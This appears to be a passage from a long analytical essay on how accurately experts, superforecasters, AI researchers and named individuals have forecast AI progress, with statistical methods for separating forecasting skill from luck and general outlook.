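| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming advancing technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, largely because the survey was still open when OpenAI announced its o3 model. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24% during that time. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that o3 had already passed the median forecast of those who answered before the announcement. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was therefore at least 16 percentage points too low, and the survey's overall forecast would also have been far too low if AI Digest had closed it in mid-December.

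Out-of-date figures hurt the forecasts in this survey, as they did in LEAP. The survey gave the best score on Cybench as 35%, because the organisers did not know that a US government institute had already measured a score of 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to the correct figure would have produced a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

The same correction applies to revenue, where the $4.7 billion figure was based on OpenAI's sales in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. That is still more than $8 billion too low, because revenue grew 4.8 times. The old figure therefore explains roughly two fifths of the error. The rest came from respondents underestimating how fast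 AI companies' sales would grow over the next year, although most of them expected AI to transform the world within 15 years.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. They gave only a 30% chance to a "high" rating for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts this as having happened, which makes the forecast an underestimate. But Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that they would be unable to resolve this question because OpenAI had replaced the rating system. The number of times these forecasters were wrong therefore depends partly on whether we accept Epoch AI's ruling.

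Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group tended to predict higher benchmark scores. The second group's predictions were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Surveys of AI researchers and the surprise in mathematics

The longest series of AI forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who have published at the main AI conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The surveys mostly ask about events decades away, so for years no one could score the forecasts.

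There were reasons to doubt AI researchers' survey forecasts even before any of them resolved. In 2022, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Some of that 13-year change may come from asking different people, because the organisers had widened the survey from two publication venues to six. The 2023 respondents also gave a date of 2116 for when machines could take over every occupation, 69 years after their date for every task, although a machine that outperforms people at every task ought to be able to do every job. Answers that vary this much with the wording of the question are weak predictions.

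Mathematics has provided the clearest test. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes for the seven Millennium problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by then. Todd reports that the median date for solving a long-standing problem like these was about 2054 in the 2024 survey.

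According to Todd, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Mathematicians have changed how they work just as quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that a quarter of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April. In 6%, the authors gave AI credit for a substantial share of the work.

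If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, the researchers' median dates were 24 to 28 years too late. But a median alone doesn't show how likely they thought an early solution was. For machines that outperform humans at everything, the 2023 respondents gave a median date of 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. If their beliefs about Millennium problems were spread over time in a similar way, they gave a solution by September 2026 less than a 10% chance. That is a poor forecast, about as bad as the superforecasters' forecasts on the XPT's AI questions, though it doesn't rule out a solution by then.

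LEAP's experts came closer when they answered in the late summer of 2025. Their median was a 60% chance by 2040, and AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* gives 20% by 2030. A 20% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.64, but that alone doesn't make the forecast unreasonable, since one in five such events should happen. The panel's question was also easier, because it counted cases where AI only gave substantial help, and the panellists had seen several more months of progress, including the Olympiad gold medals.

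*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like these may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about their field. If so, the bias did not show in the mathematics forecasts, where even the optimists predicted dates that were decades too late.

### Whether any group has stayed ahead

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, by a little. Someone who assumed that whatever a company leader promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

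Experts did better than superforecasters on the XPT's AI questions and in some of LEAP's first surveys. But forecasters beat experts on two of the same benchmarks in Steinhardt's contests, and in the spring of 2026 superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on several measures. If expecting faster progress has been an advantage, the group that had it changed at least twice in five years.

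We also cannot treat these comparisons as repeated tests of the same two groups. An "expert" was a specialist in the subject of the question in the XPT's accuracy report, anyone on a carefully chosen panel in LEAP, and anyone with a paper at a leading conference in the AI Impacts surveys. None of the comparisons follows individual people from one study to the next, the way Carhart followed individual funds over time. They show that a policymaker who picked a group based on one study would often have been disappointed by the next, but we cannot tell from them whether particular members of either group are reliably good.

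I put less weight on the company leaders' apparent success. LEAP's panellists answered fixed questions at fixed times, whereas the leaders made public statements, usually without probabilities or resolution criteria, so a reviewer has to decide afterwards which statements to count and what they meant. The leaders' boldest predictions, which Murphy and colleagues summarise as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, mostly cannot be judged yet. The leaders also had products to sell and money to raise, which would have given them reasons to make the same statements even if progress had been slower.

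The groups' shared error has usually been larger than the differences between them. The clearest case is the growth of spending on AI training. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the XPT forecasts with Epoch AI's estimate. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, and experts of all kinds expected 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91.4%. The two groups' ranges overlap, and both are well below Epoch AI's, though Epoch AI's range is an estimate and not an outcome. On METR's measure in LEAP, the forecasts of experts and superforecasters differed by six minutes, on a figure that had just doubled.

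Suppose each percentage in the table for the XPT's four AI results is the probability that a group gave to progress at least as fast as what occurred. A well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes predict progress that is too slow and sometimes too fast, so over many questions these probabilities will average 50%. The experts averaged 25% and the superforecasters 10%, so both groups were further from 50% than from each other.

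### Many failures or a few linked surprises

One reading of these results is that people consistently underestimate AI progress. Different forecasters made this mistake in 2021, 2022 and 2025, though the later ones could have learned from the earlier ones. The Forecasting Research Institute published its findings about the XPT in September 2025. Two months later, LEAP's experts forecast a LiveCodeBench Pro score for 2030 that a model matched within weeks.

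Todd suggests that forecasters may make this error repeatedly because they think in percentage points. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large an advance as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the number of problems solved, but in percentage points the first looks tiny. Starting from 4%, a forecaster who expects another two points each year predicts 10% after three years, while one who expects the score to double each year predicts 32%. Scores have to stop doubling well before 100%, but organisers tend to choose new and difficult benchmarks, where scores start low and this mistake distorts forecasts most.

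The other reading is that a few surprises have been counted many times. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contests and the XPT. Mathematics also appears in the Olympiad question, in FrontierMath, which two of the surveys used, and in the questions about Millennium problems. Todd also says that AI progress sped up in 2024 and that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. It did, which would raise scores on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks at the same time, and probably revenue as well.

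Forecasts are correlated across questions, as outcomes are. Binksmith and colleagues found that people who gave a high answer to one question in the AI Digest survey tended to give high answers to most of the others. The earlier calculation of the effective number of questions showed that when forecasts and outcomes are both correlated, a long list of AI questions provides only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

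The XPT's four results show how much depends on the choice between these readings. If the questions were unrelated and a forecaster had the odds right, the chance that the four probabilities would add up to s or less is

s⁴ / 24, for any s up to 1

The superforecasters' four probabilities add up to 0.389, and the experts' add up to 0.985. If the four results were independent and the forecasts well calibrated, the chance of a total that low would be about 1 in 1,000 for the superforecasters and about 4% for the experts. On that basis, the superforecasters clearly misjudged AI, and the experts probably did. If the four results instead reflect a single surprise, the chance is the average probability, about 10% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, and neither would be remarkable. The true chance must lie between these extremes, and the calculation is rough because each figure combines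 many people's forecasts.

Forecasters have not underestimated every kind of change, which is also evidence against a general failure. The AI Digest respondents overestimated SWE-bench scores and the public's concern about technology. In the Metaculus tournament described earlier, the crowd's forecasts were too low for benchmarks but too high for computing power and research papers. The forecasters Todd reviewed correctly predicted that the wider economy would change little. Most of the underestimates concern how well AI systems do on tests and in mathematics, and how much AI companies earn.

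On those subjects, the same error has recurred in too many separate years to be explained by bad luck on one occasion. But the dozen or so missed forecasts probably reflect only two or three independent surprises, which is too few to say which group is better at forecasting AI. More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If Bostrom does say so, the experts will score better again, but largely because they expected AI to move faster, as they did on the four earlier results.

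## Individual forecasters of AI: skill or a fortunate general outlook

Comparing groups does not show whether any particular person is good at forecasting AI. Several people have published forecasts about AI in more than one period, and most of them have graded their own forecasts. Their records are good, but nearly all of them expected faster progress than most people did, in years when progress was fast. That belief could account for much of their success.

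### Records that cover more than one period

Some well-known forecasters did well in the AI Digest survey on 2025. Epoch AI reports that Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came 3rd of 421, and that Peter Wildeford, who regularly finishes high in forecasting contests, came 14th. At the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which counts 413 entrants. Their colleague Eli Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved. This was sensible, but he was still judging a contest that his colleagues had entered.

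When people answered made a large difference, because 138 of the 413 did so before OpenAI announced o3. The AI Futures Project reports its staff's ranks within the early and late groups as well as overall, and these ranks imply that only two of the top 16 answered before the announcement. Cotra, who answered a week before it, was apparently one of the two. Kokotajlo also answered early and ranked 8th of the 138, which is a better result than his rank of 41st among all 413.

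Even Cotra, who placed third, made large errors. In a review in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had also predicted revenue of about $17 billion for the leading AI companies, when the outcome was about $30.5 billion. The revenue error hurt her ranking little because the entrants' median forecast was $16 billion.

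Cotra named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. Those probabilities imply about five successes in all. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she reports that by mid-August AI systems had completed a Pokémon game and earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, could probably write a passable visual novel, and had arguably produced mathematics good enough for a top journal. That is about four successes with more than four months left, and she estimates that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her benchmark forecasts for 2025 had mostly been too high, which is the opposite error.

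Kokotajlo has the longest record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay that imagined each year from 2022 to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that "he got it all right", then lists exceptions. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), by an outside reader, picks out 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and judges 19 completely right, nine partly right or ambiguous and seven wrong. The share judged completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

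His second long forecast, written with four others, was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, although their median dates were later. They grade the scenario by comparing the speed of real events with the speed they had imagined, so 100% means on schedule. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gave a figure of about 65% for 2025. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead raised this to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

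These percentages depend a good deal on the authors' choices. The 65% is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. For the August figure, the authors dropped some older predictions, including one that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score reached 74.5%. The scenario was too cautious about revenue, however. Todd notes that the scenario had its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

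Lifland's best-documented results are on Metaculus, where another forecaster compared him with the crowd and found them about equally accurate. Lifland was slightly worse on forecasts at the time of resolution and better over the whole time each question was open. Matching the crowd is a strong result for one forecaster, but the comparison was not limited to AI questions.

Todd's record is shorter, though his forecasts on LEAP used fixed questions and stated ranges. He counts three outcomes inside his ranges and two misses, both because he expected slower progress than occurred. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium problems by December 2027. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his method at the end of 2025, but he gives no scores for the two periods.

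The annual State of AI Report has the longest tally, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. The report publishes grades of its own predictions, which few commentators do. But 33 hits could be an excellent or a poor result depending on how likely the predicted events were, and the predictions came without probabilities.

### Two good finishes in a large field

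If 421 people with no skill entered two contests with unrelated questions, the number expected to finish in the top 5% both times would be

421 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.05

so there would be about a 65% chance of finding at least one such person. With four contests, about six of the 421 would finish in the top 5% at least twice. Anyone who looked through the results afterwards for people with two excellent finishes would probably find some and might write admiring profiles of them.

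The calculation is very different for people named in advance. Cotra, Vollmer, Wildeford and Larsen all finished in the top 5% of the 2025 survey. If they have no skill, each has a 5% chance of repeating that in the 2026 survey, and the chance that at least two of them do is 1.4%. The 2026 survey closed to entries on 25 January and asks about the whole year, so its final standings won't be known until 2027.

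That 1.4% holds only if the four succeed or fail independently. Vollmer and Larsen work together, and people who follow AI closely tend to read the same things. If all four hold the same view of how fast AI is moving, and that view determines who does well, they could all finish near the top without knowing anything their rivals don't.

### One correct belief counted ten times

Femi, an invented forecaster, expects AI to move fast but knows nothing about particular benchmarks. There are ten questions on whether a benchmark score will pass some threshold by the end of the year. The crowd gives each a 50% chance, and Femi gives each 70%. Dana, from the earlier examples, has no view on how fast AI will move but knows something about individual benchmarks, and gives five of the questions 70% and the other five 30%.

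In a fast year, eight of the ten scores pass their thresholds, including all five that Dana rated likely and three that Dana rated unlikely. Femi wins with eight correct forecasts and an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.21 for Dana and 0.25 for the crowd.

The next year is slow, and everyone gives the same forecasts as before on ten new questions. Only two scores pass their thresholds, both among the five that Dana rated likely. Dana scores 0.21 again, while Femi scores 0.41 and would have done much better by copying the crowd.

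A little algebra separates the two kinds of success. Word every question so that "yes" means faster progress. Let d be the forecaster's probability minus the crowd's, and let e be the outcome (1 or 0) minus the crowd's probability, which is the crowd's surprise. The forecaster's edge over the crowd on that question is

e² − (d − e)² = 2de − d²

Averaged over all the questions, this splits exactly into two parts:

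edge = (2DE − D²) + (2C − V)

D and E are the averages of d and e. The first part depends only on whether the forecaster was generally above or below the crowd, and whether AI outcomes were too. In the second part, C is the covariance between d and e. It is positive when the forecaster went furthest above the crowd on the questions where the outcome was furthest above the crowd's forecast. V is the variance of d, a penalty for departing from the crowd by different amounts on different questions.

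| | Fast year | Slow year |
|---|---|---|
| Femi, from general outlook | +0.08 | −0.16 |
| Femi, from particular questions | 0 | 0 |
| Dana, from general outlook | 0 | 0 |
| Dana, from particular questions | +0.04 | +0.04 |

Fund researchers make the same kind of correction when they subtract what a manager gained from a rising market before attributing any of the return to skill, or "alpha". Without this correction, two years of fast AI progress would make Femi look persistently skilled.

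*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) suggests that the best-known AI forecasters got their lead in roughly this way, by taking seriously the graphs on which AI capabilities grow by a constant factor each year, even when the implications sounded like science fiction. If Nardo is right, we should also compare forecasters with a baseline that continues that growth. Femi might have no edge over such a baseline, even in a year of fast AI progress.

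Todd's results show why the correction matters. He gave higher forecasts than most of the panel for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's measure of task length, and all three then rose faster than the panel expected. He was closer than most panellists each time, but a single belief that AI would improve quickly would have produced all three successes.

The correction makes skill harder to detect because it leaves less to measure. Suppose Dana's 70% and 30% are the true probabilities. The edge of 0.04 per question then has a standard deviation of about 0.18. For the expected lead to be twice as large as the spread due to luck, Dana would need about 84 independent questions, whereas the AI Digest survey had 11.

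A forecaster may also have different outlooks on different parts of AI, such as expecting benchmark scores to rise fast and revenue to rise slowly. Researchers should therefore subtract an average for each category as well as the overall one. But if they use many small categories, they will also subtract the knowledge they are trying to measure.

### Short timelines did not help in 2025

People who expected human-level machines soon did not lead the AI Digest survey, although they should have if a belief in fast progress always helped. On the five benchmark questions, Epoch AI's scores (higher is better) averaged −0.014 for people who expected such machines by 2030 and +0.059 for those who expected them later. The difference is tiny on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about 39% of the time.

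This fits the account of Femi's success, because a general outlook gives a forecaster an advantage only when results differ from the crowd's forecasts in the direction that outlook favours. The survey's crowd already expected fast progress. Two of the five results were well above the median forecast, two almost matched it and one was below it, so a forecaster who expected even faster progress had little to gain. A forecaster with the same outlook would have done far better on LEAP, where the typical panellist was more cautious.

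When someone expects human-level machines to arrive is also only a rough guide to their outlook on benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that a person who thinks benchmarks measure the wrong things can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect such machines to take decades. The test also left out revenue, which produced the largest surprise in the survey.

The AI Futures Project's own results are weak evidence of something more than a fortunate outlook. Compared with other entrants, its three named staff did particularly well on Cybench, where scores rose faster than the crowd expected, and on public concern about technology, which rose more slowly than the crowd expected. Someone who gave high answers to everything would have done well on the first question and badly on the second. But each of the three did worst on a question where they expected too much progress (Vollmer on SWE-bench Verified,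 the other two on RE-Bench). Four questions are far too few to distinguish skill from outlook.

### When a bold forecast comes true

People often become famous as forecasters by predicting something that hardly anyone else did. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that such a success can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to whatever they have just noticed predict them often and are sometimes right (NYU Stern, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*).

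Suppose an extreme outcome occurs in 10 of every 100 quarters. In that time, a careful forecaster predicts an extreme outcome twice and is right once. A rash forecaster predicts extreme outcomes in 40 quarters chosen at random, and is right about four times and wrong about 36 times. If the two kinds of forecaster are equally common, the rash ones will make about 80% of the correct extreme predictions.

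Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found this pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s surveys of economists. In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) reports that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts (six) had the worst overall accuracy, missing by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came closest in the final period after noticing that a jeans maker could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans, but he had ranked 43rd and 49th of 55 in the previous two periods.

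Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's recent progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for being right, but anyone who wants to rely on his next forecast should first check his others, including any that were forgotten because they didn't come true.

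Choosing which forecasts to score after the outcomes are known makes the problem worse. If we score only the occasions when AI surprised most people, someone who predicted a surprise every time would get a perfect score, however often they were wrong on other occasions.

Denrell and Fang's result does not fully apply to AI. Interest rates and inflation tend to return to normal levels, so extreme forecasts of them are usually wrong. AI benchmark scores have mostly kept rising, and consensus forecasts of them have mostly been too low. A forecaster who was always well above the consensus may therefore have had both the most correct extreme predictions and the best overall accuracy. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay looked extreme to most readers, yet more than half of the 35 claims held up completely, a very different record from that of the analyst with six hits. Telling such records apart requires scoring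 every forecast a person made, which is harder when the forecasts come as an essay.

### Whether the right outlook is itself a skill

Defenders of these forecasters can fairly object to subtracting their general outlook at all when measuring their skill, because good advice is equally useful to a government whether it rests on one belief or many. In 2021 the pace of AI was the most important thing to get right, and most people got it wrong. A government that had listened to Kokotajlo would have been better prepared than one that had listened to someone excellent at predicting which benchmarks would rise slightly more than others.

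The objection is strongest where the outlook came from an argument that others could check. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked what people could do with the language models of 2021, and what the obvious next step would be. This led him to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves, then to groups of AI agents. Vague enthusiasm for technology would not have produced that sequence, or his prediction that AI would not yet be raising economic growth in 2026. He got some things wrong in the essay, more often on politics than on technology, but he made more than one independent correct prediction.

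Even so, the outlook has passed only one or two tests. If a quarter of well-informed people expected fast progress in 2021, that quarter would look wise now, including those who had bad reasons. Kokotajlo has recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the essay seemed about right when it appeared, so others shared his outlook. A minister could have heard the same view from many people in the industry, some of whom presumably also believed things that turned out to be false.

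Better evidence of skill would come from people who changed their outlook before the pace of AI progress changed. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, do revise their views. They expected later dates at the end of 2025 than at the start. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reports that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They had just seen METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was advancing, which implied that AI was already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had imagined it would five months later.

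People who revise in both directions are not just enthusiasts, but these revisions followed the news. If the November forecast is right, the authors would have done better to ignore the news of 2025 and keep their original dates. Lifland's experience shows that judgments about which forecast was better can be premature. In August 2026 he was glad that he had once forecast superhuman coding for 2030 when his own model gave December 2028. Three months later he expected a system more advanced than a superhuman coder in 2027.

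### What a test of lasting skill would look like

None of these records follows a whole field of AI forecasters into a second period and compares their results with what luck alone would produce. The AI Digest surveys for 2025 and 2026 make a rough version of this test possible. LEAP could support a better one, because its panellists have answered new questions every month since June 2025.

The organisers should include everyone who entered the first period, even those who later dropped out, and publish the method before the second period's questions resolve. They should compare only forecasts made on the same information, so answers to the 2025 survey from before and after o3 should be analysed separately. They should then calculate each person's edge over the crowd in each period and split it into the part due to general outlook and the part due to particular questions, as in the example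 of Femi and Dana. They should repeat the calculation with a baseline that assumes past growth continues.

The main result would be the correlation between people's first-period and second-period scores on particular questions. The organisers could estimate what luck alone would produce by randomly pairing each person's first-period score with somebody else's second-period score, and repeating this 10,000 times. The earlier method of shuffling errors question by question broke up each forecaster's outlook, but this one keeps each person's set of forecasts whole, so related questions do not distort the comparison. If fewer than 5% of the random pairings gave a correlation as high as the real one, luck would be a poor explanation, provided that the forecasters had not copied one another.

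Such a test needs far more questions than the AI Digest survey offers. Suppose ten questions measure this kind of skill with a reliability of 0.1. Multiplying the number of questions by k changes a reliability of R to

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

so 100 equally informative questions would have a reliability of about 0.53. With 200 people in both periods, chance alone gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.07. A true correlation of 0.1 would be easy to miss, whereas one of 0.53 would be unmistakable. A null result from two short surveys would therefore say almost nothing about whether skilled AI forecasters exist.

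Testing a forecaster's general outlook would take longer, because each period gives only one observation of whether AI moved faster than the crowd expected. Someone guessing at random would be right five periods in a row about 3% of the time, so about 13 of 421 such people would do it by chance. The periods would also have to include at least one slowdown, since otherwise people who always expect fast progress would pass. For named forecasters like Cotra and Kokotajlo, the part of the test about particular questions can start soonest.

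## Whether accuracy carries over between kinds of question

Even if such a test eventually shows that Cotra or Kokotajlo has a lasting skill at forecasting benchmark scores, a government would still have to decide whether to consult the same person about how voters will react to AI or how likely criminals are to misuse it. Most of the AI questions that have resolved so far concern what AI systems can do and what their developers earn. Success on those questions is evidence of skill on the others only if accuracy carries over between kinds of question.

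### The kinds of AI question

| Kind | Example | What the forecaster has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | What will the best score on FrontierMath be at the end of the year? | How fast models improve and how hard the remaining problems are |
| Revenue and adoption | How much will AI companies earn next year? | What customers will pay for and how quickly organisations change |
| Political and legal response | Will the US government designate Anthropic a supply chain risk? | What officials, courts and voters will do |
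| Misuse and harm | Will people cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000? | How often accidents and attacks happen and how often they become disasters |
| Conditional | If AI matches the best virologists on a test, how likely is that epidemic? | How much one event changes the chance of another |

Forecasters can build a record much faster on some kinds of question than on others. New benchmark scores appear every few weeks. Large-scale harm is rare, so most questions about it resolve as "no" and barely help distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. Organisers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. If each of 100 conditions has a 10% chance, they can expect about ten scores, and even those may be closely related, because a single surprise in AI progress can fulfil several conditions.

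As a group, AI Digest's respondents came close on several benchmarks but forecast only about half of the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. Revenue was evidently harder to predict that year, but this doesn't show whether accuracy carries over, because the respondents who were most accurate about benchmarks may also have been the most accurate about revenue.

### Scoring the same people twice

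To measure transfer, researchers need to score the same people on two kinds of question, correlate their edge on one kind with their edge on the other, and correct the result for unreliable scores using the formula given earlier. Suppose 200 people answer questions about benchmarks and about AI laws, and the scores have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.15, the corrected correlation is 0.39. Someone whose true skill at benchmark questions is two standard deviations above average should be about 0.8 standard deviations above average on AI laws.

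That estimate would be very rough, because with 200 people, chance moves the observed correlation by about 0.07 in either direction, and the correction increases this to 0.18. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.75.

A forecaster's general outlook can also distort the result. Femi, the invented forecaster who expects AI to move fast, will do well on both kinds of question if benchmark scores rise and governments act faster than the crowd expects. If scores rise faster than the crowd expects but governments act more slowly, Femi will do well on the first kind and badly on the second. A group of people like Femi and their opposites would show strong transfer in the first case and negative transfer in the second, although nobody's skill had changed. Researchers can avoid this by removing the part of each person's edge that comes from general outlook before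 correlating forecasters' scores.

Testing only superforecasters causes a different problem. They are all good at one kind of question, so their skill on it varies little, which weakens its correlation with skill on other kinds. If the correlation is 0.5 among forecasters in general, it drops to about 0.28 in a group whose skill on the first kind of question varies half as much. Transfer could therefore be much stronger among forecasters in general than a weak correlation among superforecasters suggests.

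### Tests of general forecasting ability

If forecasting depends largely on one general ability, people who are good at one kind of question should usually be good at others. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) describes forecasting skill as a stable trait. It applies the item response models described earlier to two seasons of geopolitical forecasts.

These models normally use a single ability for each person across all questions, which builds in the assumption that accuracy carries over between kinds of question. To test that assumption, researchers could model each person's abilities on technical and political questions separately and estimate the correlation between the two. The model would already account for luck, so the estimate wouldn't need a separate correction.

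The timing of forecasts can also distort a comparison between kinds of question. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020) give an example in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*. Two people each put a 25% chance on something that happens on the third day, one forecasting on the first day and the other on the second, when more information is available. The later error is less excusable, but the accuracy score on the site they studied penalises the earlier forecaster twice as much because that forecast stood for twice as long. If benchmark questions stay open for a year and political ones for a month, a flaw like this could make someone look better at one kind than the other.

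Organisers may be able to measure general forecasting ability without waiting for a season of results. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) developed tests that predict this ability before any outcomes are known. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions and explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events. Two abilities predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence: using base rates (how often similar events happened in the past) and correctly revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

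The top 20% of people who took the test were about as accurate as superforecasters, and two thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. A newsletter post about the test, also titled *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, says the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. An organiser could therefore use it more confidently to exclude people than to choose one adviser.

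Explaining 75% of the variance means a correlation of about 0.87, well above the correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next in the Good Judgment Project. It would be surprising if an hour of testing predicted accuracy better than a year of forecasts. The two figures may not be comparable, for example if one group varied more in ability or if the researchers corrected only one figure for luck.

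A good score on such a test is some evidence that skill transfers across ordinary questions, but sensitivity to base rates may help less when AI changes how often things happen. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 26 years since the prizes began, or about 4% a year, so 5% was a sensible forecast by that standard. However, AI had solved one by the autumn.

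### Technical records and political questions

In December 2026 Nardo argued that the best-known AI forecasters' records are becoming less useful. Nardo says they earned their reputations when the main uncertainties were technical, by extending trends in what AI systems could do and using conceptual arguments to predict how the systems might come to pursue the wrong goals. In Nardo's view, what happens with AI now depends increasingly on politics, international relations, the economy and culture. Nardo asks, for example, whether the United States and China will negotiate or race, whether job losses will cause a populist backlash, and whether tensions over Taiwan will disrupt the supply of chips. Nardo argues that extending trends gives the wrong answer to such questions or no answer at all, so forecasters' success on technical questions is a poor guide to their accuracy on these.

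Nardo's main evidence is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, "What 2026 Looks Like". These are the claims that Nardo lists as right and wrong:

| Right, mostly technical | Wrong, mostly political or cultural |
|---|---|
| Language models become chatbots, then write notes to themselves, then work as groups of agents | AI causes a big surge in propaganda |
| By 2023, revenue can pay back training runs costing over $100 million | The internet splits into separate systems for different ideologies |
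| The largest training run in 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | AI censorship and personalised feeds sort people into bubbles |
| 2026 is the age of the AI assistant | AI persuasion shifts people's political views |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies shape what they say | |

The division is not exact, because the claim about revenue is economic and the one about feelings is partly about how companies behave. All four mistakes concern the power of AI and the internet to shape opinion, so a single wrong belief could have produced them. Nardo also chose the examples to illustrate the argument, although the essay's predictions as a whole were less accurate on politics too.

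Kokotajlo's general expectation of rapid change could explain the same pattern. In each of the four mistakes, he expected AI to change society more than it did. That expectation helped him on the technical claims, because AI systems improved faster than most people expected. *AI 2027* also fits this explanation. Nardo considers its technical forecasts roughly on track, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, and companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete independently. However, Kokotajlo was right that AI would not yet be raising economic growth in 2026, so he did not expect rapid change everywhere. His forecasts of political events that moved faster than most people expected would be a better test. If those were also poor, the problem would be his grasp of politics rather than his general expectation of rapid change.

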